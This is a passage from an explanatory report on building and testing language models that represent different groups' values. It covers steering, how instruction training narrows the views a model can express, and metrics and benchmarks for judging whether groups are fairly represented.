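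In two of the four datasets, sorting raters into eight shared profiles predicted their judgements about as well as giving each person their own. For judgements of toxic language, these clusters were mixed on nearly every demographic characteristic. A few shared profiles worked much less well in the other two datasets. One of those contained moral judgements, but its "raters" were individual values, rights and duties rather than people. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well profiles capture people's opinions and their judgements of offensive language than of how well they capture people's moral views.

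Users can read and correct a written profile, which they can't do with a model's internal numbers. Being able to correct it matters because different values can explain the same choices, so a profile inferred from someone's choices may be wrong. Inferring the profile also raises a privacy problem, since people may not want a company to work out their values. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people write their own profiles or build them through an interview. They leave for future work whether people feel their profiles represent them.

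### How ordinary training makes steering harder

Steering assumes that the main model can still adopt a view it doesn't favour. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing three models before and after instruction training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models had to adapt to new information in the prompt, for example by predicting a person's next survey answer from earlier ones. Instruction training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. It did not cause a similar decline on tests of general ability.

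The loss of accuracy was sometimes small, but the models also became overconfident, which gives a model advising a user little reason to ask what the user believes. When Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, instruction training lowered its accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from about 1.5 to 22 percentage points.

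Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, looked for the cause by controlling the training. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers from opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six dimensions, they trained one copy of a model toward each end. They then tested on new questions which side each copy chose by default, whether it could follow instructions to answer from either side, and whether it could recognise which side an answer expressed.

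For Llama-3.1, trained on finished answers, the averages were:

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The effect spread to family questions, which the researchers had left out of training. It also appeared with DPO and RLHF. In the DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini, the ability to follow either side fell below 25% at β = 0.05, within the range developers usually choose, but stayed above 80% at β = 2.

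The drop from 88% to 0.9% overstates what a user would notice, because it was measured on multiple-choice questions, the same format as the training. When the Llama model wrote freely, another model rated how well it argued for the opposing side on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement. That score fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so on average the model still leaned toward that side. The effect was also smaller on real survey questions about politics, where the ability to take either group's side fell from 46% to 31%.

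Commercial assistants have much more varied training, and the six that Pradhan and colleagues tested could all argue whichever side they were asked to. A developer who trains a separate model only on Group 1's care-home examples would come much closer to the conditions of this experiment. That model might serve Group 1 well but be poor at explaining to a user why her brother disagrees.

### Three remedies

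The remedy in the table is extra training on recognition, in which Dierking and colleagues showed the narrowed model a description of one side and trained it to pick the matching answer. This restored its ability to take either side while mostly preserving its default. Some of the gain may come from the similar wording of the training and test prompts. The training also hurt free writing, where only 87% of answers were usable on average and only 21% in one of the twelve runs.

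Their second remedy changes how often the model expresses each view by default. The developer sets a target, such as 60% for Group 1's view and 40% for Group 2's, and training penalises departures from it. In theory, the best model expresses each view with a probability proportional to

(share under ordinary training)^(1 − w) × (target share)^w

Here w runs from 0 to 1 and sets how strongly the target counts. In the earlier case, DPO turned a 60–40 split into 98% for A. With w at 0.5, A's share falls to 90%, and at 0.9 it falls to 68%. The penalty changes only how often each view appears, so within each view the model still favours the highest-reward responses.

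In two preliminary tests, this method moved the mix of views closer to the target but didn't reach it. The practical version also checks the mix across all relevant questions together, so a model could pass by always taking Group 1's side on care homes and Group 2's side on inheritance. The theory doesn't guarantee that the model will follow a user's instruction to take a particular side.

Spectrum Tuning, from Sorensen and colleagues' 2025 paper of the same name, starts from a model that hasn't had instruction training. Each training example describes a task and then lists several answers from the same person or source in random order. The model predicts the first answer from the description alone, so it does best by matching its probabilities to the distribution of people's answers. For later answers, it can adjust to what that person has already said. The examples come from more than 40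 data sources.

On new datasets, the trained models matched the spread of answers better than their base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in 1. They mostly adapted to individuals only as well as the base models did. They were also less capable than ordinary assistants on general tests and often failed to follow instructions such as "in five words". They would be better suited to simulating surveys than to advising families. Outside developers can't apply the method to a closed model if the company doesn't release its base version.

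### Deciding which answer a user gets

Every design except a single response that presents all views needs some way to match users with answers. If the system guesses, small groups suffer most. Suppose software correctly identifies 85% of Group 2's members and wrongly assigns 15% of everyone else to the group. If Group 2 makes up 40% of users, about one in five people who receive its answers don't belong to it. If it makes up 5%, more than three in four don't. Asking users is more reliable, and having them choose between a few plain descriptions of values would reveal less about them than a history of their conversations.

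Even a community model correctly matched to a group can stereotype it. The community models in Modular Pluralism were trained on text from news sites and Reddit, whose writers may be angrier or more partisan than the people they are supposed to represent. Feng and colleagues warn that a badly chosen set of community models could reinforce stereotypes, and that hateful groups may want models too. So a developer still needs to limit which communities it will serve.

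Tailored answers might also entrench the views people already hold. If Group 1's members hear only that the choice is theirs, they have less reason to consider what their parents would lose. None of these experiments followed users over time, so they leave this concern untested. On the other hand, people have always taken moral questions to a priest, an aunt or a friend who shares their outlook, and many would find a neutral adviser useless. A model could answer from the user's stated values and add the best objection from someone who doesn't share them, which would keep much of the benefit of tailoring without hiding the disagreement.

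Some designs need much more upkeep than others. With separate models for 20 groups, a developer must repeat its safety tests on all 20 after every change and retrain them all when it adopts a better base model. Small community models take less compute to train but must run for every question. A written profile is the easiest to maintain because the developer can give the same text to a new model, although the new model may interpret it differently.

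A general care-home adviser probably works best as one model that presents both views by default and accepts a short profile the user has written or approved. A separate model makes more sense for a community that wants to run its own, such as a congregation with members willing to check the answers.

### One decision for the whole family

Suppose a daughter in Group 1 and a son in Group 2 each ask where their mother should live. A system that serves the groups separately gives the daughter Response A and the son Response C. Both may be pleased with the advice, but their mother, who may never have used the system, can live in only one place, and each child now has the system's support for their side.

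The care-home decision affects people outside each group, so it fails Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' test for separate systems. The developer therefore needs a shared adviser whose norms all three groups could accept. Modular Pluralism doesn't avoid this problem, because its third mode needs a weight for each community, and choosing those weights means choosing an aggregation rule.

Steering can still help the siblings understand each other. The daughter could ask the model to explain her brother's view as he would put it, as long as training hasn't removed that ability.

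## Testing whether the groups are represented

A developer can follow every step so far and still end up with a care-home adviser whose answers reflect neither group's views as its members see them. The training loss measures how well the model fits its dataset, but not whether a member of Group 2 will find her view in a new answer. To find that out, the developer needs human judgements that were not used in training and a test that suits what the model is meant to do.

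### A test for each aim

If the model should present a range of views, Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring two things. Let H be the set of views that people in the reference population hold or find defensible, and M the set of views in the model's response. M ∩ H is the set of views in both.

coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

Suppose the families consulted hold five views about the care home, and a response presents three of them plus one that nobody holds. Its coverage is 3/5, or 0.60, and its validity is 3/4, or 0.75. If we measured only coverage, a response could score well by listing many views, including invented ones. A response with all five views and fifteen invented ones would have perfect coverage but a validity of only 0.25. Someone also has to merge paraphrases, or three wordings of the same view will count as three views.

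If the model should answer from a named standpoint, the test is whether naming a group moves the model closer to that group's actual answers:

Δ = D(default answers, group's answers) − D(steered answers, group's answers)

D measures distance, and a positive Δ means that steering helped. Suppose 30% of Group 2 would oppose a care home for a mother who needs round-the-clock nursing. The model opposes it 10% of the time by default and 100% of the time when a user asks for Group 2's view. The distance grows from 0.2 to 0.7, so Δ is −0.5. The model responded strongly to the request but became less accurate. A good test therefore includes several wordings of the same request and questions on which the groups agree, where steering should change little.

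If the model should match a population, a common measure is total variation distance:

TV = ½ × Σ_y |P_model(y) − P_people(y)|

The sum runs over the possible answers y. The result, between 0 and 1, is the share of the model's answers that would have to change to produce an exact match. Developers can estimate the model's frequencies by sampling many answers, reading its probabilities for each option, or asking it to state percentages. Wu and Bodhwani warn that these methods aren't interchangeable, so developers should say which one they used.

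### Two failures behind a good score

In Wu and Bodhwani's example of hidden group errors, two groups of equal size choose between two options, and the model reverses their preferences:

| | People who choose the first option | Model's answers for them | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| The other group | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Both combined | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A developer who checked only the bottom row would report a perfect match. Averaging the two groups' errors would reveal this failure, but an average over twenty groups could still hide one group's very large error, so the developer should also publish the worst group's error.

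A small error within one group can also be serious. Suppose 70% of a group gives one answer, 20% a second and 10% a third, while the model answers 70%, 30% and 0%. Then

TV = ½ × (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1

A model that answered 60%, 30% and 10% would have the same error as the 70/30/0 model, even though it keeps all three answers and the 70/30/0 model omits the view of one person in ten. Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure, can detect this omission because it becomes infinite if the model never gives an answer that some people chose. But it is then infinite whether the model omits one view or five. It is simpler to report TV with a list of the answers that the model never gives.

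### Dilemmas that divide people

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real moral disagreements. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset comes from the Reddit forum that supplied the longer scenarios in ETHICS, but it includes disputed cases, which ETHICS filtered out. The researchers gathered 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and the direct replies to them. Each reply gave a verdict on the poster's behaviour and a reason.

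Models may have memorised Reddit posts, and they tend to side with whoever tells the story. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini retell each dilemma without the forum's style, then kept only the 7.2% that it never recognised as forum material. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements, about 32 each. They asked ten models for the same number of judgements per dilemma and compared the shares of human and model judgements that found the behaviour acceptable. With only two possible verdicts, the absolute difference between these shares equals the total variation distance (TV).

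The best individual models differed from the human share by 0.25 on average, and a mixture of all the models differed by 0.22. Models were close to the human share when at least 90% of people agreed. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the error rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the mixture.

Models that always give the same verdict would produce much of this rise. Such a model misses a 50–50 split by 0.5, but a 95–5 split by only 0.05 if it picks the popular side. Russo and colleagues did find that models often defaulted to one verdict on the divided cases. That is a clear failure in a model meant to match a population, though not necessarily in one meant to give advice.

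The models also drew on a narrower range of values than people did. Ten values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values in the models' explanations, while people's ten most common values made up 35.2% of theirs. The researchers then prompted models with mixtures of values that people had used on similar topics. This cut the average error from 0.22 to 0.08, and from 0.24 to 0.11 on 300 new dilemmas.

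On the divided dilemmas, the reported error fell from 0.31 to 0.05, which looks too good. With 32 answers per dilemma, a fair coin would miss an exact 50–50 split by about 0.07 on average. The coin's low error also shows that, on this measure, a model can match a divided population by answering at random, without understanding why people disagree.

The dataset is also limited because its judgements come from people who chose to reply on one English-language forum, and it doesn't record their faith or culture. A developer can use it to test whether a model misses disagreement, but not to find out which stakeholder groups' views the model misses.

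### Asking people whether a response includes them

OvertonBench, the test that Poole-Dayan and colleagues built, starts from people's own sense of being represented. They recruited 1,208 Americans, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and used 60 questions. Fifteen were political and the other 45 came from PRISM, including "Should children look after parents in their old age?" Each participant took three questions and did the following for each one:

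1. They wrote a short answer of their own.
2. They read responses from eight models in random order and rated from 1 to 5 how fully each represented their perspective.
3. They voted on at least ten other participants' answers.

Software grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A response covered a viewpoint if the people who held it rated the response at least 4 on average. A model's score was the share of viewpoints its responses covered, averaged over the questions.

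The eight models scored only 0.35 to 0.41, partly because they all missed some of the same viewpoints. When the researchers counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the models covered it, the score rose only to 0.69. The models often missed popular views too. On a version of the test that weights each viewpoint by the size of the group holding it, a response that satisfied only the largest group on every question would score 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that. On gun control, seven of the eight models covered none of the six viewpoints.

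A model's rank also depended on the subject. OpenAI's o4-mini came first on the political questions but last on the PRISM questions in the weighted version. A developer therefore can't use a good result on politics as evidence that a model represents views on family duties well.

The main weakness is that the groups are small. About 60 people answered each question, and the software divided them into roughly seven viewpoints on the PRISM questions and ten on the political ones, so a typical viewpoint had six to nine people. On the question about diversity programmes, only one participant held one of the four viewpoints, yet the unweighted score counted it as much as the largest. OvertonBench also measures only coverage, so a model's score doesn't fall if it adds views that nobody holds.

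*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks people's written responses into separate claims and counts how many a model covers, which avoids having to group the people. This suits developers who have plenty of free text but no votes. However, someone has to decide when two differently worded claims mean the same thing.

### Counting values in health advice

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) contains about 13,000 short situations and 5,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly about health, taken from existing surveys and moral datasets. It has a test for each of the three kinds of pluralism, measuring the share of listed values that a response covers, how accurately a model answers from a given standpoint, and how far the model's answers are from those in polls.

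None of the eight models did well on coverage. The best, a small Gemma model prompted for diverse views, reached 40.6%. For every instruction-trained model, that prompt covered more values than Modular Pluralism, the system of small community models. This fits what Kim and colleagues found when they tested the system on surveys.

Part of this difference may come from length. The scoring software checks each sentence for each value, so a longer response has more chances to score. ChatGPT's responses to the simple prompt averaged 11.6 sentences and covered 32% of the values, while its Modular Pluralism responses averaged 5.2 sentences and covered 18%. A developer should compare responses of similar length so that a model doesn't appear more pluralistic just because it writes more.

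The test material needs checking too. Human annotators judged only about 80% of a sample to be about health. One situation in which answers are supposed to cover a range of values is "donating a kidney when i have only one." A good adviser would say that this would be disastrous for the donor, but saying so doesn't raise a score based on counting values.

### When an irrelevant sentence changes the verdict

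All these scores rely on a model answering a moral question in much the same way each time. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) challenged this in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* by placing irrelevant material before questions from existing moral tests. They collected 30 short texts and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a description of a picnic or a bad smell.

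The texts shifted the four models' answers by these amounts on average:

| Test | Average shift in probability |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two acts that each break a moral rule | 10 to 21 percentage points |
| Judging everyday behaviour | 6 to 48 points |
| Judging long Reddit dilemmas | up to 28 points |

Unpleasant texts also affected clear cases, lowering a small Llama model's probability of choosing the plainly moral act by about 30 points. But they were at most 9 points worse than neutral texts, so most of Llama's drop came from adding any text at all. Telling models to ignore irrelevant details didn't reliably help, and step-by-step reasoning made little difference in the one model Shaw and colleagues tested it on.

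Three of the four models were small, and the effects were weaker in the larger one, GPT-4.1. They may be weaker still in today's leading models. But a developer who fine-tunes a small open model for a community is using the kind of model that showed the strongest effects.

A single test score therefore reflects only one set of conditions. A care-home model that matches Group 2's answers when a question stands alone may not match them when the user first describes a wet walk to work. A developer should ask each question alone and after, say, ten irrelevant openings, then report the average and the range. If two models differ by less than that range, the test hasn't shown that either is better. The developer should also check individual questions, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in the total.

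Deciding what is irrelevant can itself be a moral judgement. Group 1 might think a daughter's sleepless night matters to whether she can go on caring for her mother, while some of Group 2 might not. Members of both groups should approve the added material before the test.

### What automated judges can miss

Collecting human ratings is slow, so developers often use another model to score responses. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings on the political questions from their written answers and ratings of other responses. Its average error was 0.66 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.70 for simply averaging the same person's other ratings.

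They report a correlation of 0.88 between the resulting ranking of models and the human one. But in each comparison they replaced only one model's human ratings with predictions and kept the human ratings for the other seven. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first by Gemini's predictions and seventh by human ratings. The models' scores were close together, so small errors could reorder them, but a developer would want to use the judge to choose between similar models.

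Errors can also affect some groups more than others. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested 23 models as judges of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. By default, they tended to agree most with White, college-educated raters. Giving the judge a demographic profile increased its agreement with some groups but reduced it with others, particularly minority groups. The GPT-4o-mini scores in Ali and colleagues' experiment could be skewed in the same way.

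Model judges that agree with one another may share a mistake. In one comparison in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with one another about the quality of an answer, but only 58% and 66% as much on two more subjective measures. A high correlation with human ratings can also mislead. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, an automated judge correlated better with human evaluators than the evaluators did with one another, but it overrated the best models, underrated the worst and did not reflect the variety in people's opinions.

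Automated judges can still help by discarding obviously poor versions during development, but it is sensible to leave the final choice to people. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) supports using models to help estimate a group's overall view, with regular human checks, but warns that they may misjudge marginalised or small groups.

### Blind ratings from enough group members

The final raters should belong to the groups the model is meant to represent. They should say how well each response from the trained model and the original model represents their own view. PLURAL's human evaluation reported only which response was more typical of a country. The responses should be unlabeled and in random order, because a member of Group 2 who knows that a response came from "the model trained on your values" may let that description influence her rating. Each group should also rate the answers written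 for the other group, since a model that satisfies both groups with the same vague answer hasn't learned either view.

Russo and colleagues showed 100 people unlabelled pairs of explanations, one ordinary and one that combined several human value profiles. Participants found the combined version clearly more pluralistic, but preferred it in only 51.6% of comparisons. They were rating a different version of the method from the one that cut the average error by almost two-thirds, but the result suggests that a large drop in error may barely affect which explanations users prefer.

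Even a good model can look bad if there are too few raters. The table shows the effect of sampling error alone when a group splits evenly between two answers and the model matches that split perfectly. The last column gives the chance that a random sample misses everyone who holds a view shared by one in ten members of the group.

| Group members sampled | Average TV for a perfect model | Chance of missing a one-in-ten view |
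|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 35% |
| 30 | 0.07 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.04 | under 0.01% |
| 300 | 0.02 | practically zero |

If only ten group members are surveyed, a perfect model looks worse than the model in the earlier example that left out the views of a tenth of its group. Surveying about 30 members is enough to discover most views held by one in ten, but estimating how common such a view is to within 5 percentage points takes about 140. Where a group is too small or hard to reach, the developer should publish the uncertainty and say when a result is unclear. Sampling the model costs much less than surveying people. If an answer never appears in 300 samples, the model probably gives it less than 1% of the time.

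### Where tests are scarce

Wu and Bodhwani's survey, which runs to October 2026, found that only 29 of 70 works stated both a pluralistic aim and a human population to test it against. Some works had more than one such pair of aim and population, so there were 38 pairs in total. Of these, 18 involved matching a population, 16 involved steering a model and only four involved presenting a range of views.

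All four treated the population as a whole, and none tested whether a model covers the views that people in a particular country or subgroup consider reasonable. So a developer who wants to know which arguments Group 2 finds defensible, and whether the model presents them fairly, has no established test to use. These counts depend on one coder's decisions and strict entry rules, so they don't rule out earlier attempts. Wu and Bodhwani propose asking several well-sampled groups the same contested question and recording which views each group finds defensible, including disagreements within the group.

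### Results that should stop a release

The developer should set its limits before seeing any scores. These results should lead it to reject or rework a model:

- The total error falls after training, but the error for any one group clearly rises.
- A model meant to match a population never gives an answer that a tenth of some group chose.
- A response meant to present the range of views omits one that a group widely holds, or attributes to the group a view that its members reject.
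- Naming a group moves the model further from that group's real answers, or creates a difference on a question where the groups agree.
- Members of a group, rating blind, feel no better represented by the trained model than by the original.
- Irrelevant openings change the answers by more than training improved them.
- The model looks better only to an automated judge, or only because its responses are longer.
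- The developer has too few raters from a group to tell success from failure. It should recruit more of them or stop claiming that the model represents that group.
- The model states falsehoods or recommends something that the developer's fixed limits forbid, however highly the groups rate it.
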